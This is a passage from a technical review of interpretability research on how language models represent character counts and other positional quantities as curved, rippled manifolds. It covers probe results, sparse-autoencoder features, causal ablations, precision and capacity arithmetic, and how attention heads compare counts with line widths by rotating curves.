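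In every model except GPT-2, three components explain about 94% to 98% of the variance, so these curves take up fewer dimensions than Haiku's. GPT-2 is weak on every measure, and size doesn't explain why. The largest version, GPT-2-XL, predicted only 19.7% of newlines, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, in particular how much formatted text they contain.

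The columns of the table also rank the models differently. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher probe score than Pythia-410m but gets far fewer newlines right, so a readable count isn't enough for good line-breaking. A model also has to infer the line width and predict the length of the next word. Gemma-3-4B has the second-lowest probe score but the most concentrated averages. Averaging over many tokens removes the scatter around each count, so the averages can form a tidy curve even when the signal on individual tokens is noisy. The probe scores alone don't establish that these models count characters, because the number of tokens since the newline would predict the number of characters fairly well.

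Sinii and Balagansky then examined sparse autoencoder features for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Many of the features that varied most with position had hill-shaped tuning curves. One in Llama peaked near character 62, and one in Gemma peaked near character 69. In each model, the peaks of the top twenty features were spread over almost the whole line. When the researchers projected the average activations onto the span of the selected features, the path nearly matched the original in Llama and Gemma. The match was looser in GPT-2, whose features also had less regular tuning curves and peaked more often near the ends of the line.

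Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, provide some evidence that such hills are not just produced by a sparse dictionary dividing up a smooth curve. A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for an MLP layer, trained to compute the layer's output from its input using features that are mostly inactive. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, they found eight transcoder features with clean peaks at particular character positions. Seven of them closely followed the tuning curve of a single neuron in the original MLP, and most of these seven also had nearly the same input and output weights as the matching neuron. In this layer at least, some of the model's own neurons are therefore tuned to ranges of the count.

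#### One turn per line

Sinii and Balagansky's online version, published by T-Tech, also measures how far each curve rotates in the plane of its first two components. They computed the angle θ of the average activation at each position p and fitted the line

θ(p) = ω·p + c

so that the curve completes a turn every T = 2π/|ω| characters. T came to 154.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B. Since the lines were 150 characters long, each curve makes about one turn per line. Adding up the average steps instead gives about four fifths of a turn for Llama. Its angle moved in the same direction at 99% of steps, compared with only 58% for GPT-2, which is hardly a consistent rotation.

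The period matches the line length, but the experiment used only one line length, so it can't test whether the model sets its period to fit the line. The leading components of a smoothly changing sequence tend to be the slowest waves across the measured range, so a period of about 155 may reflect the range of positions in the data more than a period built into the model. Repeating the measurement at several line lengths would help to separate these explanations.

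#### Causal tests in Llama

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) includes the causal test that the replication lacked. It also reports a helix-like curve in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, where three components capture 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Two components rotate as the count grows and the third rises almost steadily, so the same small subspace contains both a bend and something close to a magnitude direction. Removing the three components made line breaks land much further from the target width, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

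They then asked whether a tidier helix would make the model count better. They defined an ideal helix with the point

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T)

for each count v, and rotated it to fit the model's own averages. They trained a small set of added weights to pull the average activation for each count towards its ideal point, without ever rewarding a correct line break. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

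Two further results complicate this apparently strong evidence that the helix drives the behaviour. First, ordinary training helped more than training on the helix itself, even though it barely improved the helix's shape. The ideal helix explained 0.69 of the variance before training, 0.73 after ordinary training and 0.93 after helix training. Second, when Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell no further than 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore come from changes outside those three coordinates, even when the model is trained towards the ideal helix.

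The curve also appears in tasks other than line-breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct represents the target length of a string and the current position within it on matching curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Besides bracket depth, Bassi and Tomar looked for place codes for the indentation level of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number (0 for numbers below 10, 1 for numbers below 100, and so on). They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The table below gives the best score of a linear probe on held-out tokens and the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance among the averages. Scores are accuracies, except for numeric magnitude, where they are R².

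| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1 |
| Indentation | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.803 | 1–4 |
| Bracket depth | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 1 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.688 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column form one-dimensional manifolds like Haiku's character count, but they use "one-dimensional" in a different sense. Haiku's curve is one-dimensional because a single number fixes a position on it, though it bends through six dimensions. Bassi and Tomar require the first component to hold more than 90% of the variance, which means that the averages lie close to a straight line. A representation that clearly meets this criterion therefore resembles a magnitude direction more than a place code.

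Bracket depth may not even be represented as position on a line. Only depth 0 has a direction clearly different from those of depths 2 to 10, which are nearly identical. If ten of the eleven averages coincided and the other lay elsewhere, a single component would capture all of the variance, although the model would be representing only whether a bracket was open. But the similarity could also hide small, orderly differences, because a large component shared by all the averages would push every cosine towards 1. The probe scored at least 99% on its training tokens but only 53% to 57% on new ones. Chance is about 9%, so the probe did find some information about depth, but it had also learned many associations with particular tokens that didn't carry over.

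This also weakens the paper's explanation of which quantities get clean representations. Bassi and Tomar propose that the cleanest are those the model can compute locally from the token's identity, including bracket depth and table column. But an opening bracket can occur at any depth, and the same separator marks every column of a table, so both quantities require the model to keep track of earlier tokens, as character count does.

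For the Gemma models, they also counted the selective and monotonic features among the twenty that varied most with each quantity. The figures come from the layer with the most selective features.

| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B: selective | Gemma-2-2B: monotonic | Gemma-2-9B: selective | Gemma-2-9B: monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table row | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
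| Numeric magnitude | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The selectivity threshold is harder to meet when a quantity has fewer values. Indentation has six levels, so a feature with activity 1 at one level, 0.5 at each neighbouring level and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 1/3. Its peak is exactly three times its mean, which just misses the threshold. A smoothly overlapping place code for indentation could therefore score badly, while a set of isolated detectors would score well. The features for indentation and table rows mostly responded to the first level or row, with little resolution beyond it. The paper's summary also reports place-code features for table columns and in all three models, but it gives no feature counts for columns, and Qwen3-4B had no sparse autoencoder to examine.

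Numeric magnitude is the clearest negative result. Its averages need four or five components and show no clear order. None of the twenty features is monotonic at any layer in either Gemma model. Many of the features are selective, but their tuning curves are erratic, so a model can have many selective features without an orderly place code.

Bassi and Tomar contrast this with the monotonic representations that Heinzerling and Inui found, which they mistakenly attribute to "encoder models". Heinzerling and Inui worked with models such as Llama 2, which, like Gemma and Qwen, are decoders that generate text from left to right. The results more likely differ because of the tasks. Heinzerling and Inui studied facts about people and places, and AlQuabeh and colleagues, who found numbers in order along one axis, used short prompts containing little besides the numbers. Bassi and Tomar took numbers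 from ordinary web text, where a four-digit number may be a year, a price or part of an address. Averaging over such different uses could blur an ordered representation that the model has.

Their patching experiment shows that a few directions hold much of the information the probe can read. They replaced a token's projection onto the top three components with the projection from a token that had a different value, then ran the probe again.

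| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0.919 → 0.181 | 0.942 → 0.111 | 0.859 → 0.211 |
| Indentation | 0.926 → 0.434 | 0.947 → 0.282 | 0.901 → 0.382 |
| Table row | 0.718 → 0.135 | 0.819 → 0.129 | 0.744 → 0.111 |
| Bracket depth | 0.496 → 0.154 | 0.456 → 0.192 | 0.464 → 0.049 |

Replacing three random directions changed these accuracies by no more than 0.01. For numeric magnitude, the R² scores fell far below zero, but these results are hard to interpret because the probe for Gemma-2-9B already scored −2.92 before patching, and in Qwen3-4B even random directions lowered the score by 3.10. The effect on numeric magnitude in Qwen3-4B was only about seven times that of random directions, which contradicts the paper's claim that it was more than 28 times as large in every case.

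The larger limitation is that the experiment measures only what a probe can decode. The three components are defined as the directions along which the averages differ most, so swapping them should cause probe errors whether or not the model uses them. Gurnee and colleagues and Todd and colleagues measured the effect on line breaks, but Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that they have no comparable test of behaviour.

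### When the curve forms during training

If a model needs the curve to predict line breaks, the curve and accurate prediction should appear together in training. Chaudhari tested this in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, using a small transformer trained on synthetic text with a fixed line width. The model went through an abrupt shift in training, called a phase change, driven mainly by the formation of an ordered one-dimensional manifold for the character count. Line-break prediction became accurate at the same time. Early in training, removing the count subspace had no effect. As the manifold approached its final shape, the same ablation raised the loss more and more and suppressed the line-break token.

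Chaudhari interprets the change as an escape from a saddle point, a region where the loss is nearly flat overall but curves downwards in some direction. In support of this, the updates to the attention weights were concentrated in a few dimensions during the transition, and a downward-curving direction briefly appeared in the loss. Smaller initial weights also made the transition slower.

The timing and the growing effect of the ablation make it less likely that the manifold is a by-product of a skill the model acquired another way. The fixed width makes the result more surprising, because a model that always breaks lines at the same length could in principle do so with only a magnitude direction and a threshold. The fixed width also limits how far the result extends to Haiku, which has to infer the width from earlier lines and compare the count with it.

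## Precision and capacity of the two codes

Whether a transformer benefits from spreading a quantity over several dimensions depends on how finely it must distinguish values and how much residual stream capacity the quantity takes from other information.

Precision is the distance between the vectors for two adjacent values, divided by the noise:

precision = ‖v(s+1) − v(s)‖ / σ

A transformer is deterministic, so its noise is the spread among activations for the same value in different contexts, rather than random firing as in neurons. Some of this spread comes from interference by other features in superposition, and some comes from errors in the model's own estimate. For simplicity, we assume the spread has the same standard deviation, σ, in every direction. At a precision of 2, the halfway point between neighbouring values is one σ from each, so picking the nearest value is right only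 about 68% of the time. Capacity has two parts, the number of dimensions a quantity occupies and the norm (length) its vectors need.

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, relate precision to Fisher information, a standard neuroscience measure of how sensitive a code is to small changes in a quantity. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, Fisher information is the squared speed at which the activation moves as the quantity changes, ‖dv/ds‖². Integrating the speed over the whole range gives the length of the path the activation traces. Bending this path without stretching it leaves the speed, and so the local precision, unchanged, but lets the path fit into a smaller space.

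### Why a long line is expensive

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a model representing counts up to 150 along a straight line must trade vector length against resolution. To tell 42 from 41, their vectors must differ by more than a threshold set by the noise. Keeping that spacing for every count makes the vector for 150 far longer than the vector for 1, which causes problems for a transformer, while shrinking it reduces the model's resolution.

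For instance, if neighbouring values are 2σ apart, 150 values span 149 gaps, or 298σ. Centring the line on the origin halves the largest norm to 149σ.

Normalizing vectors to a standard length R further limits how well a magnitude direction can represent values. If the values lie on a ray from the origin, so that v(s) = s·u, they all become R·u and the value is lost. Adding an offset b perpendicular to u preserves the value. The vector b + s·u makes an angle of arctan(s/β) with b, where β is the length of b. This angle lies between −90° and 90°, so even an infinite line covers an arc of at most 180° on the sphere.

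The values also bunch up towards the ends of that arc. Suppose s runs from −L to L in 149 equal steps. An offset of β = L/10 spreads the line over 169°, but makes the middle steps about 100 times as wide as the end steps. The end steps are widest when β = L, but the line then covers only 90°. Even with that offset, if noise of size σ enters after normalization, R has to be almost 300σ to keep the last two values 2σ apart.

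This is the worst case, however. Normalization acts on the token's whole vector, and the count is only one part of it. The rest of the vector acts as a large offset, and if it is much longer than the line, normalization divides all the counts by nearly the same number, so the line stays almost straight and evenly spaced. The limit of π therefore matters mainly for a quantity that makes up a large share of the vector. A model can still use a line, but a long and finely divided one takes up much of the available norm.

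### The same values on a curve

A closed curve in six dimensions can hold the same 150 values:

x(θ) = (R/√3) · (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)

Consecutive values differ in θ by 2π/150, which is 0.0419 radians or 2.4°. The three pairs of coordinates trace circles at one, two and three times the basic frequency, with equal weight. Every point has norm R, so normalization has no differences in length to remove.

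The second pair moves twice as fast as the first and the third moves three times as fast, so the speed per radian is R·√((1 + 4 + 9)/3) = 2.16R. One step covers 2.16 × 0.0419 = 0.0905 radii. For a step of 2σ, R has to be 2σ/0.0905, or about 22σ. The same calculation gives the norm for other arrangements:

| Arrangement of 150 values, 2σ apart | Dimensions | Greatest norm |
|---|---|---|
| Centred line | 1 | 149σ |
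| Circle | 2 | 48σ |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | 4 | 30σ |
| Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 22σ |
| One dimension per value | 150 | 1.4σ |

Most of the reduction in norm comes from the first few dimensions. Bending the line into a circle cuts it by two thirds, while going from four dimensions to six cuts it by about a quarter.

The comparison overstates the curve's advantage in two ways. Most values on the line are closer to the centre than 149σ, and their root-mean-square norm is 87σ, about four times that of the six-dimensional curve. The closed curve also makes 150 a neighbour of 1, which could cause serious errors in a model deciding whether a line of text is full. Leaving a gap between them fixes this but increases R. If the loop has 180 evenly spaced positions and the count uses 150 of them, R rises to about 26.5σ, still far below 149σ.

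### Ringing

To find the similarity of two values on this curve, take the dot product of their vectors and divide by R². The first pair of coordinates contributes cos θ₁ cos θ₂ + sin θ₁ sin θ₂, which equals cos(θ₁ − θ₂), and the other pairs do the same at their own frequencies. The similarity therefore depends only on the angle θ that separates the values:

S(θ) = (cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ)/3

This can also be written as cos 2θ · (1 + 2 cos θ)/3, so it crosses zero at 45°, 120° and 135°.

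| Values apart | 0 | 10 | 19 | 31 | 53 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.63 | −0.02 | −0.44 | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| Distance on the curve | 0 | 19σ | 31σ | 37σ | 31σ | 36σ |
| Distance on the line | 0 | 20σ | 38σ | 62σ | 106σ | 150σ |

The similarity drops to about −0.44 some 30 values away, climbs back to just above zero, then falls again, a pattern called ringing. It occurs in this example because each cosine averages to zero around the loop. The similarities between one value and all 150 must therefore add up to zero, so negative ones balance the positive peak.

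Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Haiku's average activations, in its feature decoders and in 150 probes, each trained to recognize one count. Each probe responded most to its own count, less to counts further away, and slightly more again to counts beyond those.

Their explanation starts from an ideal code with plenty of dimensions, in which 150 vectors of length one form a ring, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest. A table of their similarities has a narrow band of high values along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Reducing the vectors to k dimensions while changing this table as little as possible means keeping its k leading eigenvectors, the patterns that account for most of it. Because similarity depends only on separation around the ring, these patterns are sine and cosine waves. A narrow band contains many frequencies, and removing the high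 ones leaves a wider band with ripples on both sides. In signal processing, a sharp edge rebuilt from too few frequencies ripples for the same reason.

The pattern also appears when nobody chooses the waves in advance. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve with two rings of raised similarity. Adding dimensions or shrinking the zone of attraction made the curve bend and ring more. In three dimensions, the points could settle into a shape like the seam of a baseball.

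Haiku's curve is close to the wave construction. Waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible choice. Some mismatch is expected because waves have the same resolution everywhere, while Haiku's features widen as the count grows.

#### Confusing distant values

When a long path is packed into a small space, values that are far apart along the path can end up close together in the space. Kriegeskorte and Wei show this with 30 evenly spaced values encoded by two simulated neurons. They put the values on a straight line, a gentle curve and a tight fold, all of the same length. Fisher information was identical for all three because the distance between neighbouring values was the same. But the fold brought its two sides close together, so the responses carried less information about which of the 30 values was present. The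 loss was greater under high noise.

In the 150-value example, noise of σ is harmless, since values 53 apart are still 31σ apart on the curve. If the noise grows tenfold, neighbours are only 0.2 standard deviations apart and can't be separated in either code, but the codes differ for values further apart. On the line, values 53 apart are 10.6 standard deviations apart, and noise carries an activation past the halfway point less than once in ten million times. On the curve they are 3.1 standard deviations apart, and this happens about 6% of the time. It happens only about 3% of the time for values 31 apart, so the rebound in similarity makes the more distant value easier to confuse. Noise therefore causes mostly small errors on a line but can cause large ones on a tightly packed curve.

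The trade-off is most extreme when the code uses only the highest frequency. The code then goes around a circle three times over the range and needs a radius of only 16σ in two dimensions, but values 50 apart land on the same point. The lower frequencies distinguish one turn from another.

Attention heads have some protection from ringing, because softmax exponentiates the scores. If a head multiplied the similarities in the table by 10, a token 53 values away from the best match would get less than a ten-thousandth of that match's weight. Gurnee and colleagues say this is why ringing does little harm in Haiku's attention.

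### Ripples without a need for precision

Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping values distinguishable, but ripples can also come from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two years or two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. Simple word-embedding models learn only from these co-occurrences. Their vectors follow the leading eigenvectors of a table that records how much more often each pair of words occurs together than by chance. When the entries depend only on the time between the words, the eigenvectors are again waves. The slow waves produce loops and arcs, and the fast ones produce ripples.

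The mathematics is nearly the same as in the squeezing argument, but it involves no pressure for precision. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in a large language model. When they removed every sentence containing two month names, the shapes largely remained in the embeddings, because the use of many other words also varies with the season.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the study of superposition. Most work on superposition assumes that features are uncorrelated, which makes interference something for the model to minimize. Prieto and colleagues studied correlated features by training models to compress lists of which words occur in passages of internet text. They found that clusters and cycles arose naturally, and more so in models trained with weight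 decay.

A rippled curve for years or months is therefore weak evidence that a model needed the resolution. The character count is different because the text doesn't state it at each token, so the model has to compute it rather than learn it from which words occur together. The co-occurrence theory doesn't directly explain why the result should be curved.

Ripples improve resolution regardless of what produces them. Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes to read years from the embeddings and found that each additional higher-frequency wave reduced the error. In their theory, co-occurrence decays exponentially with separation, and the amplitude of a wave with frequency k is proportional to 1/√(1 + ℓ²k²), where ℓ is the decay length. At high frequencies, amplitude falls as 1/k while the wave oscillates k times as fast, so each new wave adds about as much to the squared distance between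 neighbours as the one before, though it adds less variance.

Measuring a curve's dimensions by variance can understate how much some components help separate neighbouring values. In the 150-value example, the third frequency holds a third of the variance but supplies 9/14, or 64%, of the squared distance between neighbours. The components that hold the last 5% of the variance in Haiku's count could therefore matter more for telling 41 from 42 than that figure suggests.

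### Narrow tuning, wide tuning and the job to be done

Neuroscientists have studied the same trade-off by asking how wide tuning curves should be. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, found that the answer depends on how many quantities the neurons encode at once. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain why. For a single quantity, doubling the width of every tuning curve doubles the number of neurons that respond to a given value but halves the slope of each curve. Fisher information depends on the squared slope, so each neuron contributes a quarter as much, and the total falls by half. For two quantities, such as a location on a plane, doubling the width makes four times as many neurons respond, so the total stays the same. In general, with D quantities and width w, Fisher information is proportional to w^(D−2).

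For a scalar quantity, then, narrower tuning is better, up to a point. *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces* reaches the same conclusion for quantities with a limited range, such as a character count. But Eurich and Wilke (2000), in *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons*, point out that extremely narrow tuning curves overlap too little, which makes the code much worse. In the earlier ten-value example, if each feature fell to zero one step from its peak, all the features would be zero for 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9.

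Pouget et al. (1999) conclude in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves* that whether narrow or wide tuning is better also depends on how noise is correlated across neurons. This matters for transformers because much of their noise is interference from other features, which is unlikely to be independent across directions.

Narrow tuning also uses more dimensions. In Kriegeskorte and Wei's simulations of neurons tuned to the orientation of an edge, wide tuning curves produced responses that lay nearly on a circle, with almost all the variance in two dimensions. With narrow tuning curves, the responses lay on a curve that wound through many dimensions. The distance between two responses soon stopped growing as the orientations moved further apart, so responses to orientations 30° apart could be as far from each other as responses to orientations 90° apart. Haiku's ten overlapping features in six dimensions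 fall between these extremes.

Precision alone doesn't explain why some neurons have peaked tuning and others have monotonic tuning. *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) looks instead at what the next stage has to compute. In its model, a few noisy sensory neurons drive a larger number of downstream neurons through weighted sums. Salinas specified the kinds of responses the downstream neurons should produce, then searched for the sensory tuning curves that approximated them with the least error.

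The best sensory curves were peaked when the desired responses went up and down across the range, and monotonic when the responses only rose or only fell. This pattern held with more noise, a limit on total activity or a different mix of stimuli, and changing the mix alone never produced monotonic curves. When Salinas asked for responses that varied strongly in the middle of the range but were predictable at its ends, he got a mixture of peaked and monotonic curves.

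Salinas's result helps explain why the codes in Haiku and Qwen suit their tasks. A line limit that varies between documents calls for responses that peak at different counts, whereas the evidence that one number is larger than another rises steadily with their difference, which suits a monotonic response. But Salinas restricted each neuron to a peaked or monotonic curve with a limited firing rate. Without such restrictions, he notes, an invertible linear mixture of the tuning curves works equally well, since the downstream weights can undo the mixing. The residual stream has no fixed set of neurons, so the only part of his result that carries over is that the useful response shape depends on which functions later layers have to read from the stream.

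Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that representing a quantity in extra dimensions gives a transformer's later layers more functions of it to choose from, with better resolution as one possible benefit. If a quantity z has to be readable by a linear projection and every vector must have length one, two dimensions are enough. One coordinate is proportional to z and the other makes up the length, so the values lie on an arc. If later layers also need z², z³ and so on up to the power p, each in a single linear step, the curve has to extend through p + 2 dimensions.

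### How precise is Haiku's count?

The resolution argument assumes that Haiku separates adjacent counts, but it doesn't do so on a single token in the early layers. The 150 probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained on activations after layer 1 had a root mean squared error of 5 characters. If noise along the curve causes all of that error, adjacent counts are about 0.2σ apart, a tenth of the precision in the worked example.

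At that precision, a line doesn't need very large norms. Its 150 values reach only 15σ from the centre, compared with 2.2σ for the six-dimensional curve, although the ratio is unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues also fitted a linear regression at the same point in the model and got an R² of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would mean an error of about 5.3 characters, and the error is smaller in their data, which contain more low counts. One direction in Haiku's activations therefore gives the count about as precisely as 150 separate detectors do. That direction may just be a projection of the curve, but its existence means that the resolution seen on one token in layer 1 doesn't by itself require a curve.

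The error also limits how tightly Haiku can have packed its curve. A precision of 0.2 matches the tenfold-noise case, in which the equally weighted curve began to confuse values 53 apart. If Haiku made that mistake on 1% of tokens, the errors would add 28 to the mean squared error, more than the observed total of 25. Haiku must therefore separate distant counts better than the equally weighted curve does, perhaps by giving the low frequencies more weight.

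Precision seems to improve in later layers. Across the first four layers, the similarity between Haiku's probes became more sharply peaked and the ringing grew stronger, as the squeezing argument predicts for a curve that bends more. This supports the argument better than the layer-1 error does, because sharpness and ringing increased together in the model itself.

Efficient coding, which may account for the compressed spacing of numbers, could also explain why Haiku's features widen as the count grows. Large counts are rarer, since every line passes through 10 but only long lines reach 140. They are also harder to compute, because the model estimates them from the lengths of more tokens, and fine divisions are wasted on an uncertain estimate.

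### Short ranges and coarse tasks

If long ranges make a straight line impractical, short ranges should need fewer dimensions. Haiku's representation of the characters remaining on a line of text fits this prediction. Gurnee and colleagues studied it for values below 40, and two components captured 92% of the variance, compared with six components for 95% in the character count. By the same arithmetic, a circle with a radius of 13σ can hold 40 values 2σ apart, while 150 values needed a radius of 22σ in six dimensions. Near the end of the model, where the remaining characters and the length of the next word matter only from about 1 to 15, the representations of both quantities curve only moderately.

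A long range can also be easy to represent if the task requires only coarse distinctions. When Hindupur and colleagues had Qwen compare numbers, two-digit pairs always differed by at least 10 and three-digit pairs by at least 100. Even at Haiku's estimated precision of 0.2σ per unit, numbers that differ by 10 are 2σ apart, and a line from 10 to 99 extends only 9σ on either side of its centre. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how Qwen would separate 57 from 58. Some of the difference between the two models may be due to the resolution each task requires.

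### Room for other quantities

The simplest way to measure how much of the residual stream a curve uses is to give each quantity its own dimensions. Qwen's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, enough for 3,584 lines or 597 six-dimensional curves. This comparison is roughly right for the character count, which is present on almost every token.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study how many dimensions a layer needs to hold m sparse features, of which at most k are active at once. Each feature has a value between −1 and 1, the activation is a sum of vectors scaled by these values, and a later layer must read every value by a dot product, with an error below ε. They prove that, for a fixed ε, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. They also prove that any such code needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions,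 so the number can't be much smaller. If the later layer could read the values nonlinearly, about k log(m/k) dimensions would be enough.

The square comes from interference. When a layer reads one feature, every other active feature adds its own value times the overlap between its vector and the reading vector. To keep the total error below ε with k features active, Garg and colleagues make each overlap smaller than ε/k. Random vectors have overlaps that small if the number of dimensions is proportional to k² log m / ε².

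In this formula, a smaller error ε requires more dimensions. An on/off feature with values 0 and 1 needs an error below 0.5. A magnitude direction that fits 150 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 has gaps of 2/149, so it needs an error below 1/149, about 75 times smaller. If every feature had to be that accurate, this construction would need about 5,600 times as many dimensions. A model could avoid this by making the vector for that one quantity longer, but that brings back the problem of large norms.

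A place code tolerates larger reading errors. If ten evenly spaced features cover 150 finely separated values, each activity goes from 0 to 1 over about 17 values, so the layer can read it with an error about 4.5 times as large as on the line. This cuts the required dimensions by a factor of about 20. However, each quantity now has two active features instead of one. If all the active features belonged to such quantities, k would double and k² would quadruple. By this rough count, the place code still needs only about a fifth as many dimensions as the line. The advantage disappears when the task is coarse, because a line with ten distinguishable values already tolerates an error of 0.11, and adding more features would only increase the interference.

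## Comparing quantities by rotating and matching curves

To detect that a line of text is nearly full, Haiku has to compare the character count s, stored at the current token, with the line width t, stored at the newlines that end earlier lines. An attention head can compare them if its score, the dot product of the current token's query and a newline's key, is highest when s is close to t. This has to hold for any width, because widths vary between documents.

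### Why straight lines don't match

If the model stored both quantities on magnitude directions, and the head read s along one and t along the other, the score would be s·t. At a count of 42, a newline with width 42 would score 1,764, one with width 50 would score 2,100 and one with width 150 would score 6,300. The widest line would always have the highest score, and every score would grow with the count.

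Adding fixed offsets doesn't help. If the query comes from b + s·u and the key from c + t·w, the score has the form

A + B·s + C·t + D·s·t

where the head's matrices determine the four constants. For any given s, this is a straight line in t, so it is highest at one end of the range and can't peak in the middle. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason why Haiku's counts need more than one dimension.

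Dividing the vector (s, 1) by its length moves it from a line onto an arc, where the dot product of the vectors for s and t peaks at s = t. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, describes a version of this method. But the peak is almost flat. The score for 42 against 42 is 1, and for 42 against 43 it is 0.99999985. The method also requires the model to normalize these entries separately, whereas a standard transformer normalizes the token's whole vector.

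### The smallest repair

A second dimension solves the problem if it holds the square of the value. Let the query be (2s, −1) and the key (t, t²). The score is then

2st − t² = s² − (s − t)²

The term s² is the same for every key, so it doesn't affect which key scores highest. The other term is zero when t = s and negative everywhere else. At a count of 42, widths of 41, 42 and 43 score 1,763, 1,764 and 1,763, while a width of 50 scores 1,700. Adding 16 to the first entry of the query moves the peak to s + 8. Yang and colleagues use the same construction to look up a token by its position.

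The keys now lie on a parabola, and their length grows roughly as the square of the value. The key for 42 has a length of about 1,765, and the key for 150 a length of about 22,500. The scores of neighbouring values still differ by only 1, so at 150 an error of one part in 22,500 in the key's length is enough to cancel the difference. Normalizing each key separately would break the match, because the key would become (1, t)/√(1 + t²) and the narrowest line would score highest at every count.

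### Rotating a curve

Sines and cosines also produce a peak, but with vectors of constant length. Place s on a circle at the angle ωs, where ω is the angle per character. Rotating the circle by ωε moves the point for s to the point for s + ε:

cos ω(s + ε) = cos ωε · cos ωs − sin ωε · sin ωs

sin ω(s + ε) = sin ωε · cos ωs + cos ωε · sin ωs

The multipliers cos ωε and sin ωε depend on the offset but not on s, so one fixed matrix shifts every count by the same amount. If the query is the rotated point and the key is (cos ωt, sin ωt), their dot product is cos ω(s + ε − t). With several circles turning at different frequencies, the score is the sum

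cos ω₁(s + ε − t) + cos ω₂(s + ε − t) + …

Every term reaches its maximum at t = s + ε.

If the six-dimensional curve from the previous section has 180 positions around the loop, each character corresponds to 2° on the first circle, 4° on the second and 6° on the third. A count of 42 is then at 84°, 168° and 252°, and a line width of 50 is at 100°, 200° and 300°. A head with an offset of 8 rotates the count by 16°, 32° and 48°, which places it exactly on the width. The table gives this head's score, averaged over the three circles, as the line fills up.

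| Count | 12 | 22 | 32 | 37 | 42 | 47 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters remaining | 38 | 28 | 18 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Score for a width of 50 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

In a document with 80-character lines, the same head would peak at a count of 72.

The peak is broad. If the head multiplies these scores by 10 before the softmax, the newline's weight relative to other tokens halves between counts of 42 and 37, and falls by a factor of 14 by a count of 32. A larger multiplier would sharpen the peak, but an exact match would need a very large one. Yang and colleagues cite a bound on how far softmax attention can be from attention that selects only the best token. With n tokens and a gap of γ between the best score and the next, the weights differ by at most 2n·e^(−γ) in total. Keeping this bound below 1/4 with 1,000 tokens requires a gap of about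 9. Adjacent widths on this curve differ by only 0.003 in score, so the head would have to multiply its scores by more than 3,000, which would also magnify every error in the count. If the competing widths were all at least 10 characters away, a multiplier of 34 would be enough.

### Which curves can slide

If a curve on a sphere doesn't cross itself, the dot product of two of its points peaks when their values are equal. To match values that differ by a fixed offset ε, a single matrix has to move the point for every s to the point for s + ε, sliding the curve along itself. In six dimensions the matrix has 36 entries, but shifting by 8 characters puts six conditions on it for each of 142 counts, or 852 in all, and an arbitrary curve won't satisfy them. A head could still use the matrix that fits best, but its peak would then fall at the wrong width for many counts.

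Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, studied this requirement in grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. They wanted to explain how a code for location could let the animal work out the effect of a step in the same way wherever it starts, so they required each displacement to have its own matrix that updates the code correctly from every starting point. For a position on a loop, a standard theorem implies that the code must be a constant plus a mixture of sines and cosines, with two dimensions for each frequency. A stretch of an ordinary line can be treated as part of a very large loop.

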